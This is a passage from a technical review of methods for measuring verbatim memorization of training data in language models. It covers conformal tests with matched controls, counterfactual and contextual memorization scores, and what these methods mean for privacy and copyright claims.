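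The criticism is partly fair. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues ran two controls, which scored the test books against unrelated books and against the outputs generated for those books, and they report that chance matches were far below their results. They also found that GPT-4o covered only 7.4% of the books from the same kind of summaries before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories raised the scores only slightly in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, while fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. But unrelated books are a weak control. A new book by the same author, with summaries of its own plot, would be better because it would share the author's habits of phrasing without having been in the training data.

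The objection is weak for long matches, which no plausible rate of chance matches could explain. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, and the longest run in the study exceeded 460 words. The average of 48.5% is a less reliable estimate of how much the models memorized, because most of it depends on runs of fewer than ten words.

For personal records, matching five-word runs has the same weakness as the 5-token membership rule, since both accept an invented number in a common sentence. Five-word matching also misses a real phone number printed on its own, because the number is only one word.

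### What model release reports use

Some developers publish memorization results when they release a model. Cooper and colleagues, citing the reports for Llama 3 and Gemini, say the standard test is discoverable extraction with greedy decoding. Google's 2024 tests of Gemma 2 are a typical early example. Google took a uniform sample of the training data, prompted the model with 50 tokens and compared the next 50 with the original, first requiring an exact match and then allowing an edit distance of up to 10%. The exact rate was below 0.1%, and the approximate rate was somewhat higher but still low.

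Google also ran an automated search for personal data on the memorized outputs. It found no highly sensitive details, and less sensitive ones in 0.00026% of the memorized data. The developers consider this an overestimate because the search tool ignores context and flags some harmless text. The search could also miss personal data. If a model produced a correct phone number but the rest of the passage differed from the training text, the output would fail the match criterion and the search would not examine it.

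Some newer reports on open models use graded scores. *Apertus* (2025) describes ROUGE-L tests on prompts of 50 to 5,000 tokens. The developers first removed highly repetitive passages that a model could complete without memorizing them. Scores stayed at baseline level even for text that the models had seen up to 128 times. An approximate criterion was sensible because the developers had excluded some tokens of each passage from what the models learned to predict. Such a model could get one of those tokens wrong and fail an exact-match test while getting most of the passage right.

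*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports tests in which the model received the first half of a training document and continued it. The developers compared the continuations with the originals using word-level edit distance and ChrF++, a score based on shared runs of characters and words. On average, the continuations differed clearly from the originals, but the highest scores showed that the model came very close to the original text of a few documents. Those scores matter more than the average to the people named in those documents.

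## Comparing with text the model never saw

An evaluator can separate memorization from predictability by running the same test on similar text that was not in the training data, as in the "repeat after me" experiment. Only scores above those of the unseen text count as evidence of memorization.

The comparison needs matched controls, which are texts the model was not trained on that resemble the tested text in source, format and length. The evaluator scores both in the same way. If the tested text comes from Wikipedia entries written before the model's training cutoff, the controls might be entries written after it. Some extraction studies have made this kind of comparison, but mostly as an informal check that unseen text scores much lower. Cooper and colleagues use the controls to calculate how high a score must be to count as evidence of memorization.

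### The conformal test

For texts sampled from a large collection, they use a conformal test, which ranks the score of one text among the scores of the controls. It has five steps:

1. Fix the model, the prompts, the way of generating text and the scoring rule, and choose the highest acceptable false positive rate.
2. Draw N controls at random and score each one, for example by the probability that the model generates its suffix after its prefix.
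3. Score the text under test, called the candidate, in exactly the same way.
4. Count the controls that score at least as high as the candidate, and calculate the p-value below.
5. Report the candidate as memorized only if p is no higher than the chosen rate.

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 controls and accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%. Two controls score at least as high as the candidate, so p = (1 + 2) / (5,000 + 1) = 3/5001, or about 0.06%. This is below 0.1%, so the evaluator reports the candidate as memorized, but would not have done so with a limit of 0.05%.

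If the candidate is a non-member drawn in the same way as the 5,000 controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking. To get a p-value of 0.1% or less, it has to rank in the top five, and the probability of that is 5/5001, just under 0.1%. This holds for any distribution of scores. Ties count against the candidate, which can only make false positives rarer.

The 1 in the numerator stands for the candidate itself, so p cannot fall below 1/(N + 1). The strictest possible false positive rate is therefore 0.02% with 5,000 controls and 1% with 99.

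### Exchangeability

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that if the candidate were a non-member, shuffling its score with the control scores would make no statistical difference. To meet this condition, the evaluator has to select the controls by the same rule as the candidate and fix the procedure before seeing any scores. An evaluator who tries ten prompts on the candidate and keeps the best result has to do the same for every control.

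The controls also have to be as hard to predict as the text being tested. Suppose someone tests whether a model memorized addresses of the form first.last@enron.com, and takes the controls from a company that gives its staff random usernames. The model would rarely guess a control, so even an Enron address it guessed from the person's name would seem memorized. Better controls would be unseen addresses that follow the same pattern and come after similar emails.

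A poor match of this kind inflates the reported privacy risk. Controls that were in the training data without the researchers knowing usually lower the reported risk by raising the threshold, as the 12 Wikipedia passages with older text did.

### Limits of the guarantee

If the evaluator counts near-copies as members, a low p-value is evidence only that the model memorized something close to the candidate. In the Dana Reyes record, allowing one edit would leave open whether the number in the training data was 555-0142 or 555-0143. A high p-value doesn't rule out memorization, since another prompt might produce a higher score.

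A p-value of 0.06% means that a non-member would do this well about six times in 10,000. It is not the chance of being wrong about this particular text. If an evaluator tested 5,000 strings and none of them had been in the training data, a limit of 0.1% would produce about five false reports of memorization.

This matters to anyone who publishes a list of leaked records. To keep the chance of any false report below 5%, an evaluator with 5,000 controls could test at most 250 candidates under the simplest correction. Testing 5,000 candidates and keeping that chance below 0.1% would take about five million controls. Other corrections are less strict and instead limit the expected share of false reports on the list. Cooper and colleagues applied neither kind. The simplest correction would have required far too many controls, and they were mainly interested in claims about one candidate at a time.

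The false positive rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the evaluator might have drawn. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with 5,000 controls and a limit of 0.1%, the true rate lies between 0.03% and 0.20% for 95% of sets and is above the certified rate for 44% of sets.

### Wikipedia passages of different lengths

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which was not trained to follow instructions. They took 5,000 passages in the training data from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the December 2023 cutoff, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to reproduce the next 10 or 50 exactly under greedy decoding.

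| Length of suffix | Members reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The false-positive floor is the lowest false positive rate the controls can support in this test. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 377 members and 91 controls, which gives a floor of (1 + 91)/5001, or 1.84%. That is about 24% of the member rate, so an evaluator who tested only members would have overstated the evidence for memorization by roughly a third. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 37 members and one control, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

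These results do not show whether the model memorized any particular passage, such as one containing a person's details. Greedy decoding gives each passage a score of either 1 or 0, so all 377 reproduced members tie with the same 91 controls and have the same p-value of 1.84%. A stock phrase gets the same p-value as an unusual sentence that the model could hardly have guessed. The results also do not show that the model failed to memorize 24% of the 377, because a model can memorize predictable sentences too.

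Members and non-members are harder to tell apart when the suffix is shorter. With a one-token suffix, the model was right for 65% of members and 58% of non-members. Both rates fall as the suffix gets longer, but the rate for non-members falls faster.

Generation probabilities are more informative than greedy outputs because the evaluator can use them to rank passages. To keep false positives to about 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95. A 50-token suffix needed only a probability above 0.0000089 (about 1 in 110,000), because unseen passages of that length almost never exceeded that threshold.

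Once the threshold is set, Cooper and colleagues subtract the expected false positives to get the calibrated memorization rate:

calibrated memorization rate = share of members above the threshold − false positive rate

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the calibrated rate was 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token suffixes. The greedy test gave the opposite ranking, with about ten times as many matches for the short suffixes. If the controls are well matched, the calibrated rate is a minimum, because it leaves out memorized passages that score below the threshold.

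The same calculation helps compare models. A larger model also predicts unseen text better, so it may complete more training passages without having memorized more of them. Cooper and colleagues tested three sizes of OLMo 2 on the 50-token suffixes, this time letting the models choose from their whole vocabulary and leaving out the 12 contaminated controls. At the 0.1% limit, the calibrated rate was 2.74% for the 7B model, 3.68% for 13B and 3.70% for 32B. At the 10% limit, it was 15.78%, 19.82% and 23.22%. The two larger models are indistinguishable at the strict limit, but the overall increase with size remains after allowing for better prediction.

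The 24% figure shouldn't be applied to phone numbers. Ten tokens of encyclopedia prose often just complete a familiar phrase, while seven arbitrary digits can take ten million values, so a correct phone number may be good evidence of memorization even though it is short. The evaluator would still have to test the model on control numbers from similar unseen documents, including some where the prompt contains a nearly identical number, as with the fax numbers that multilingual models completed.

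### Stronger attacks and false positives

A 2025 workshop paper, *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?*, compares extraction tests that use different kinds of prompts and approximate matching. Stronger attacks often identified more samples as memorized, but they also tended to have higher false positive rates. At a fixed false positive rate, some methods that required more computation extracted less than simpler ones. If a developer switches to a stronger attack and finds more apparent leaks, the additional ones may therefore all be false positives.

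A rough formula helps to explain this. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, estimate the chance that a model outputs a text it never saw as, at most, about

false positive rate ≈ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

Someone who tries 100 prompts to obtain a four-digit phone extension has about a 1% chance of getting it by luck, since there are 10,000 possible extensions. For an arbitrary seven-digit number, the chance is 0.001%. This calculation assumes that all plausible continuations are equally likely, which is rarely true of ordinary language. It still shows why each extra prompt adds to the risk of a false positive, and why a long, unusual passage is much stronger evidence than a short one.

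### A compression test and a new quotation

Cooper and colleagues used Jalen Brunson's remark to pass a test that has a strong attack but no matched controls. The test uses the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of the target text divided by the length of the shortest prompt a search can find that makes the model produce it. A ratio above 1 counts as memorization, on the reasoning that a short prompt can produce a longer text only if the model has stored the rest.

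The test's designers checked for false positives. AIhub's *Rethinking LLM memorization* (2024) reports that text posted online after a model's training period has a low ratio. According to Cooper and colleagues, the original controls were 100 random strings of tokens and some sentences from Associated Press articles published after the training cutoff, and none of them counted as memorized. But the designers ran these controls only on Pythia models, while their main results came from Llama-2-7B-chat and Phi-1.5. Random strings and news sentences are also a poor match for famous quotations, which tend to be short and simply worded.

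Cooper and colleagues ran the search on Llama 2 13B. For "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", a line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, it found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token text, a ratio of 1.21. For Brunson's remark, the ratio was 23/22, or 1.05. Both count as memorized under the rule, although Llama 2 cannot have seen Brunson's remark.

The counterexample has some weaknesses. In 11 of Cooper and colleagues' 16 runs, the original software reported success with a prompt that failed to produce the target under greedy decoding. They therefore changed the success condition to an average probability of at least 0.9 per token. Over 23 tokens, this guarantees a probability of only about 9% for the whole remark. A penalty for the words that the prompt shared with Brunson's remark might also bring the ratio below 1. One example shows that false positives can occur with this kind of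 test, but not how often. It also doesn't establish whether Llama 2 memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

### Comparing whole books

A conformal test suits a random sample of passages, but a court may want to know how much of one particular book a model has memorized. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues scored every passage of a book in Llama 3.1 70B's training data and every passage of a newer book by the same author. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The passages overlapped heavily, so each part of a book appeared in many suffixes.

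The highest score in the newer book sets the threshold, because it shows how predictable the author's unseen prose can get. But the newer book may quote older text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data. A single famous quotation could raise the threshold close to 1, and the test would then miss nearly all the memorization in the older book.

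The researchers therefore removed contaminated passages from the control books. They used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to search the web for the origin of the highest-scoring passages, and a person checked each one before removing it. They then set the threshold by rounding the highest remaining score up to the next power of ten. Coverage here is the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one suffix scoring above this threshold.

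| Book in the training data | Control book | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The thresholds are tiny because each is the product of 50 token probabilities. A passage reaches 10⁻²¹ if the model gives each token a probability of about 38%, which is high for a word in a novel. Most passages above the thresholds are still far too improbable to obtain by repeated prompting.

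A fourth pair of books, both by Joseph Finder, gave a very different result. *Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, but its scores were almost indistinguishable from those of his 2025 novel *The Oligarch's Daughter*, and only one passage exceeded the threshold of 10⁻²⁴. The method evidently doesn't find memorization in every book a model trained on. The threshold also has to be set separately for each model. For *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it was 10⁻³⁶ with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

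These coverage figures have no false positive rate, because each threshold comes from the highest score in one book. A longer control book, or another book by the same author, could easily contain a more predictable passage and so raise the threshold. But even a threshold 100,000 times higher removes less than a fifth of the coverage, as the last column of the table shows. The researchers also left quotations in the older books, so some of the coverage may be quoted passages that the model memorized from other sources.

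When no matched book exists, Cooper and colleagues suggest a looser control. For example, an evaluator testing Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories has no new ones by Doyle to compare them with, but could use recent mysteries by other writers and report that the match is imperfect.

### Enron emails and spam

A loose match is harder to justify when a better one is available. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in hidden tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on web text, then fine-tuned it on the Enron emails. It recovered few personal details. Of 3,000 email addresses, only 16 had at least an even chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts.

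To check that such results reflected memorization, the team compared 10,000 Enron texts with 10,000 texts from the TREC 2007 Spam collection, which the model had not seen. They took the idea from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). Each text was 100 tokens long, and the model had 512 attempts to restore a hidden quarter of it. The Enron texts had higher probabilities throughout the distribution, and the team concluded that their measure captures memorization rather than generalization.

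The two sets of emails differ too much to support this conclusion. Fine-tuning on Enron emails teaches a model the company's names, signatures and business vocabulary, so the model would probably also give unseen Enron emails a higher probability than emails from a spam collection. Some of the difference may well come from memorization, but the experiment can't show how much. The team fine-tuned the model themselves, so they could have held out a random sample of Enron emails as controls.

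### The objection to controls collected afterwards

In a more general objection, Zhang, Das and colleagues consider an author or publisher who wants to convince a judge that a developer trained a model on a certain text, but who doesn't know what else was in the training data. They argue that fairness to the developer requires knowing how often a model trained without that text would still appear to have memorized it. Measuring this rate would mean training many models without the text and testing each of them on it. An evaluator who collects non-members afterwards instead tests one model on many texts, which does not measure that rate.

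They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical model that, when trained without a particular article, still predicts it perfectly in half of all training runs but always predicts other unseen articles badly. A test that treats good prediction as proof of training would lead to a false accusation against the developer in half of those runs. But the test's false positive rate, estimated from other unseen articles, would be zero because none of them would ever trigger it.

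Another problem is distribution shift, where the controls differ systematically from the tested text. Articles published after a training cutoff mention later events and may cover different subjects. These differences alone may make older articles easier for the model to predict. Several studies have found that the members and non-members in common benchmarks are easy to tell apart without any information from the model.

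The cutoff date may be unreliable. Developers sometimes update a model without changing the official date, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces distribution shift, but it can make the test very weak. If a developer last copied a news site a year before the cutoff, none of the site's articles from the month before the cutoff will be in the training data. Recent articles have also had less time to spread across the web, so the model is less likely to have memorized them.

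### How far the conformal test answers the objection

Zhang and colleagues show in an appendix that the example of the odd model is not a problem for a test based on ranking. If the evaluator draws the tested article at random from a pool of 5,001 similar articles, the chance of drawing the one on which the model behaves oddly is only 1 in 5,001. The false positive rate is therefore still correct on average. The conformal test relies on the same reasoning, so this part of the objection doesn't undermine the Wikipedia results.

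Someone who tests a text for a particular reason has not chosen it at random. This is true of a novelist who sues over her own book or a person who finds their own phone number in a model's output. If the model happens to behave oddly on that text, adding more controls won't reveal the problem.

The conformal test doesn't solve distribution shift, because it assumes exchangeability, which requires that there be no shift. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching can only be a best effort, and recommend that evaluators report how they chose their controls. Their own Wikipedia controls may also be imperfectly matched. Many other pages in the training data may cover an event from 2022 but not one from 2024, so the model might complete a sentence in the 2022 entry with facts it learned from those pages.

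Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about Harry Potter. Even if J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne, a model trained without the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because so many other web pages mention him. A model could easily learn a name or date from other pages and produce it in a 10-token suffix, but it is unlikely to produce 50 exact tokens this way. The Wikipedia results for long suffixes are therefore more reliable than those for short ones.

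Uncertain cutoff dates are a smaller problem. If some controls were in the training data, they can only raise the threshold, so the evaluator misses some memorization but does not wrongly label more text as memorized. When the training data is public, as it is for OLMo, the evaluator can check whether a text was in it and only has to determine whether the model memorized it.

Both groups accept long verbatim outputs as sound evidence. Zhang and colleagues do so because a long, unusual passage has so many plausible alternatives, and they also accept tests with randomly drawn strings planted in the training data. Passages like those in *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ are harder to judge, because nobody will ever see the model produce them. The only evidence that the model memorized them is that they score higher than anything in another book, and Zhang and colleagues object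 to this kind of comparison. A passage far above the threshold is still fairly convincing, but one just above it is weak evidence, because a different control book might have put it below.

Two of the same researchers have since tried choosing separate controls for each tested item. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) studies image classifiers and compares each tested image with similar images that the model had not seen. This avoids training extra models without the tested image, and it was nearly as accurate as methods that do train them. The method assumes that similar images would get similar scores if the model had seen none of them. A control that is too similar hides memorization, because its score also rises when the model has memorized the tested image, while one that is too different is of little use for judging that image.

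For a phone number, the closest controls are other numbers in the same format, placed in the same sentence. If the model gives the real number a much higher probability than thousands of alternatives, neither the format nor the sentence can explain the difference. A common area code could explain it, unless the alternatives share that code. A random number that the evaluator plants in the training data is a more reliable test, because any of the alternatives could have been planted instead.

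## Counterfactual memorization

A matched control is a different text from the one under test, so part of any difference in scores may come from the texts themselves. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing how well models trained with and without the same text predict it. The gap between them measures how much the text contributed. If there is no gap, the models didn't need the text to learn its contents.

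Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score for each training text x:

mem(x) = mean of M(f, x) over models f trained with x − mean of M(f, x) over models f trained without x

M(f, x) is how well model f predicts x. The researchers measured this by per-token accuracy. They gave the model the true text up to each point and counted how often its most probable next token was correct.

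Suppose an evaluator trains eight models, and each text below is in the training data of four of them. The accuracies are invented:

| Text | Trained with it | Trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please do not hesitate to contact us" | 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.92 | 0.94, 0.92, 0.93, 0.93 | 0.94 − 0.93 = 0.01 |
| A record with Dana Reyes's address and phone number | 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 |

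All eight models can complete the common phrase, so an extraction test would count it as a success, but its counterfactual score is close to zero because the models learned it from other texts. The record scores high because no other text contains its details.

### Four hundred models for each collection

Random variation between training runs hides the effect of a single text when only two models are compared, one trained with the text and one without. Training many models for every text would take far too much computation. Zhang and colleagues therefore took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections (news articles, web pages and English Wikipedia) and trained 400 small models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could score every document in a collection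 with the same 400 models. Rankings based on only 192 of the models were almost identical to the full ranking.

The highest scores went to unusual text, such as passages in capitals, tables, lists and pages in several languages. Reports of specific events came next, and pages built from a template scored lowest. These examples are from the news collection:

| Document | Score |
|---|---|
| A 1937 report on job discrimination, all in capitals | 0.65 |
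| A recipe for pork and vegetable soup | 0.58 |
| A report about a Texas student's suspension | 0.28 |
| A template notice about new stock options | 0.04 |

The most difficult documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them. A score near zero can therefore mean that a text was easy to predict without training on it or hard to predict even with training.

The ranking of these documents is more informative than the size of their scores. The models had about 112 million parameters and made 60 passes over their training data, although they began to overfit after about five. Developers usually train large models on far more data with far fewer passes.

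The same models can help trace an output's source. The researchers measured how much training on one document changed the models' accuracy on a different text. They applied this measure to articles generated by Grover, a model trained on the news collection. One generated article gave exchange rates for the Azerbaijani currency on April 15, and a real article with the rates for March 15 had a clear influence on it. The two articles had nearly the same wording but different euro rates. Such influence can identify a likely source for an article's form, but it doesn't show that the article's figures are real.

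### Averages over models and tokens

The score describes the average result of training a certain kind of model on a certain kind of data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that it does not measure memorization in any specific model. This matters to someone who wants to know whether a particular chatbot has memorized their address, because models trained on identical data can memorize different texts, as the five retrained models in the near-copy experiments did.

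The score is also an average over all the tokens in a document, which can hide memorization of a personal detail. In the collection of web pages, Zhang and colleagues found placeholder pages for former school pupils, each giving a person's name and high school inside a standard text of about a hundred words. Four of these pages scored between 0.02 and 0.04. If the school's name takes up five of 120 tokens, memorizing it perfectly would raise the score by at most 5/120, or about 0.04. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the models memorized where these people went to school. Evaluators interested in personal data should calculate the score for the sensitive tokens alone.

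### A secret in many documents

Suppose Dana Reyes's phone number appears in 20 documents, and an evaluator calculates the score for one of them. Each model trains on a random quarter of the collection, so a model that doesn't train on this document still has a 99.6% chance of training on at least one of the other 19 (1 − 0.75¹⁹). Leaving out one document therefore changes very little, and the score is close to zero. But a model is more likely to output a number that appears in several of its training documents, so someone who treated the low score as a sign of safety would badly underestimate the privacy risk.

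Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in the news collection. Among about 38,000 documents with near-copies, the correlation between the number of near-copies and the score was −0.39. They consider this an advantage because they wanted to filter out common text and find rare information. That makes sense for a template, but not for a password that someone pasted into 20 public files.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect directly. They used 1,000 unique question-and-answer records, plus another 100 records that each appeared as the original and four copies with one token of the answer replaced. They fine-tuned 1,000 GPT-Neo 1.3B models, each on a random half of the data. Their score used loss, a measure of error that falls as the model assigns the true text a higher probability, so its values are not comparable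 with the accuracies above. To test extraction, they prompted the models with each question and compared the output with the true answer.

| | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual score | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| BLEU score of the output | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-copies had about a third of the counterfactual score of records without them, but their outputs were about five times as similar to the true answer. When a model did not train on the original, the chance that it also missed all four altered copies was 1 in 16. A BLEU score of 0.36 is well below the usual threshold of 0.75, so many of these outputs were not close copies.

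The last row suggests a way to detect the problem. For a unique record, training on the record itself improved the models' predictions of it far more than training on any other record did. For a record with near-copies, training on one of the copies helped almost as much as training on the record itself. When the ratio of these two effects is close to 1, a low counterfactual score may therefore be misleading.

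A simpler remedy is to treat all 20 documents as one item and compare models trained with all of them to models trained with none. This comparison is the relevant one for a privacy estimate because it shows whether the models learned Dana Reyes's number from the training data at all. Removing a single document shows only that deleting that page would not protect her. Before removing all 20, the evaluator has to find every copy, including those in another format.

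### High scores without extraction

A text can also have a high counterfactual score even if the model never outputs it. Suppose models trained with a 50-token passage predict 90% of its tokens correctly, while models trained without it predict 30%. The score is 0.6, which would be among the highest in the news collection, but the models trained with the passage still get five tokens wrong. Under greedy decoding, a model departs from the true text at its first mistake and may not return to it, because it then continues from its own incorrect token.

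Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a related gap in small models they trained on web text. Their membership inference test, which predicts from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data, sometimes scored 0.97 (0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect) even when they could not extract any of the texts.

Counting such texts as leaks would overstate the risk of extraction. They can still cause harm, however, because revealing that someone's record is in a collection such as psychiatric case notes can be damaging. Zhang and colleagues also expect that a model may well output a high-scoring text if someone finds a suitable prompt.

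The two kinds of test can also rank whole datasets differently. *The Model's Language Matters* (Mishra, Boutet and Magnana, 2025) compared medical texts in four languages. Spanish had the most tightly clustered counterfactual scores, with more than 95% below 0.02, which suggests little memorization. Yet five-word prompts extracted over 6,000 distinct passages in Spanish and fewer than 1,000 in English. This is weak evidence of a real conflict, because the extraction test used models that generate text, while the scores came from separate models that sort texts by length.

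### Estimates from saved checkpoints

Nobody is likely to train a leading commercial model hundreds of times to check for memorization, so researchers have looked for cheaper substitutes. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They compare a model just before and some time after it trains on a group of texts. Part of any improvement comes from the model getting better at language in general, so they subtract the improvement on unseen texts over the same period:

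effect = (trained texts after − trained texts before) − (unseen texts after − unseen texts before)

If accuracy rises from 40% to 46% on the trained texts and from 39% to 43% on the unseen ones, the effect is 6 − 4 = 2 percentage points. The method assumes only that the model would have improved equally on both groups if it hadn't been trained on the first, so the groups don't have to be equally difficult.

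This method needs no retraining and measures the actual model instead of an average over many models, but it doesn't score individual texts. The researchers applied it to Pythia models, whose developers released a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps. About a million sequences fall between two consecutive checkpoints, and the researchers sampled 100 to represent each group. One memorized phone number would have no visible effect on a group's average.

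In the experiments, larger models memorized more and retained it for longer. By the end of the first pass through the data, memorization was no longer detectable for many groups of texts, and it was strongest for the groups the models had trained on last. Individual texts from the earlier groups may still have been memorized.

Unless an extraction test includes a comparison with how the model would have performed without training on the text, it relies on the assumption that the model would have failed. Lesci and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable only for long, complex strings.

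### Contextual memorization

In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter comparison. When a model trains repeatedly on data that doesn't include a text, its loss on that text first falls, as the model learns the language, and later rises, as it begins to memorize other texts. Counterfactual memorization compares models at the same stage of training. Contextual memorization uses the lowest loss that the model without the text reaches at any stage:

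contextual score = (lowest loss without x − loss with x) / lowest loss without x

The contextual score is zero if the model trained with x has a loss no lower than the lowest loss reached by the model trained without x. Suppose the loss without x is now 2.5 but was 2.0 at its lowest. If the loss with x is 1.0, the contextual score is 0.5. Replacing 2.0 with 2.5 in the formula gives a counterfactual score of 0.6. If the loss with x is 2.2, the counterfactual score is 0.12 and the contextual score is zero.

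In the second case, someone could still infer from the loss that the text was in the training data. Ghosh and colleagues accept this because they want to separate memorization from learning, and they describe counterfactual memorization as the measure aimed at privacy. A contextual score can therefore miss some privacy risks by design.

It also requires retraining without each text, so it saves no compute unless the evaluator uses a proxy. In experiments with artificial languages, the researchers replaced the retrained model's loss on a text with the original model's loss on an unseen string that was equally frequent in the language. They warn that equally frequent strings may not be equally hard to predict. For ordinary text, they used a second model as a reference, much as GPT-2 had been used in earlier research. They tested OLMo-1B, which had different training data, on 10,000 strings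 that Pythia-1B had reportedly memorized. OLMo-1B predicted 52% of them with at least 90% accuracy, and on 39% it did at least as well as Pythia-1B. They conclude that these strings are predictable from context and that extraction tests overstate privacy risks.

One of their own examples, a line of web code containing a cryptographic checksum, shows a problem with this reasoning. The checksum is a long run of letters and digits that looks random, yet OLMo-1B completed it perfectly. No knowledge of web code would let a model work out those characters, so OLMo-1B must have seen the checksum in its own training data. A phone number that appears on many websites could look predictable for the same reason.

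### Memorization in bits

Morris and colleagues divide what a model knows about a text into generalization, which is knowledge of how such texts usually look, and unintended memorization, which is information about that text in particular. They measure the second part by asking how much the model helps to compress the text beyond what a reference model can do:

unintended memorization = log₂(larger of P_model(x) and P_reference(x)) − log₂ P_reference(x)

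Unintended memorization is measured in bits. Suppose a reference model gives a seven-digit phone number a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is no better than guessing, and the tested model gives it 1 in 8. The unintended memorization is log₂(10,000,000 / 8), or about 20 bits. If the reference model also gives the number a probability of 1 in 8, the unintended memorization is zero.

The measure therefore depends on the reference model. If the reference is a model of the same family trained without the text, the measure is a form of counterfactual memorization. But in their experiments on real text, the researchers used reference models trained on a larger collection that included the tested model's training data. Such a reference may have memorized the phone number too, and the measure would then count the number as generalization. Using such references avoids retraining for each text,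 but it can understate the risk for the same reason as the comparison with OLMo-1B.

The team also trained small models on random strings, where there is nothing to generalize, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If this holds for larger models, one with 6.9 billion parameters can store about 25 billion bits. Spread evenly over 300 billion training tokens, that is less than a tenth of a bit per token. But a model could use its capacity unevenly, with 23 bits storing one phone number in full and none used for most other texts.

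On real text without duplicates, the models completed fewer training texts as the training set grew, until the rate was almost the same as for unseen texts. The researchers attribute the remaining completions to generalization. This is reasonable for the average text, but the models could still have memorized a few records even when the rates are nearly equal.

### Prior-aware memorization

The cheapest substitute needs only the finished model and a sample of its training data. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give an example of generic completion: a model may continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" just because the name is a common placeholder. They therefore count a suffix s as memorized after a prefix p only if it meets two conditions:

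P(s | p) > m

P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition is that the model is reasonably likely to output the suffix after its true prefix. The second is that the suffix is much more likely after that prefix than after others. To estimate P(s), the researchers prompt the model with 5,000 random passages from the training data and average the probability that the suffix follows. This average can replace retraining if a suffix that is common in the training data also has a high probability after unrelated text.

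To check the method, Tiwari and colleagues compared the ratio with a counterfactual score for 50 prefix-suffix pairs from Wikipedia, where each suffix named a person, place or other entity. They trained small GPT-2 models with and without each pair and found a correlation of 0.71 between the two measures. With only 50 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.54 and 0.83. They describe their measure as a way of ranking texts, not a calibrated replacement for the counterfactual score.

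The researchers removed only the exact pairing of prefix and suffix, so the retraining data still contained the same names elsewhere. Both measures therefore give a low score to a suffix that occurs in many places, and we can't tell from their agreement whether such a suffix is safe.

The researchers then tested Llama and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters. With the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that would previously have counted as memorized failed the second condition. This share was highest for names of four tokens. They also tested 1,000 sequences from a 2023 extraction challenge, each of which occurs only once in The Pile, and judged about 40% of them statistically common. An exact sequence that occurs once can still have many near-copies, which may explain part of this result.

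These percentages depend on the threshold n. The researchers set it by splitting stock sentences such as "Thank you for your time and consideration" in half and averaging their ratios. But a model is far more likely to write "and consideration" after "Thank you for your time" than after a random passage, so the threshold may be high. A sequence could fall below it even if the model rarely produces that sequence after unrelated text. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold doesn't guarantee any particular false positive rate. For 50-token suffixes, between 4 and 29 sequences passed at every threshold they tried, so those percentages are based on small numbers.

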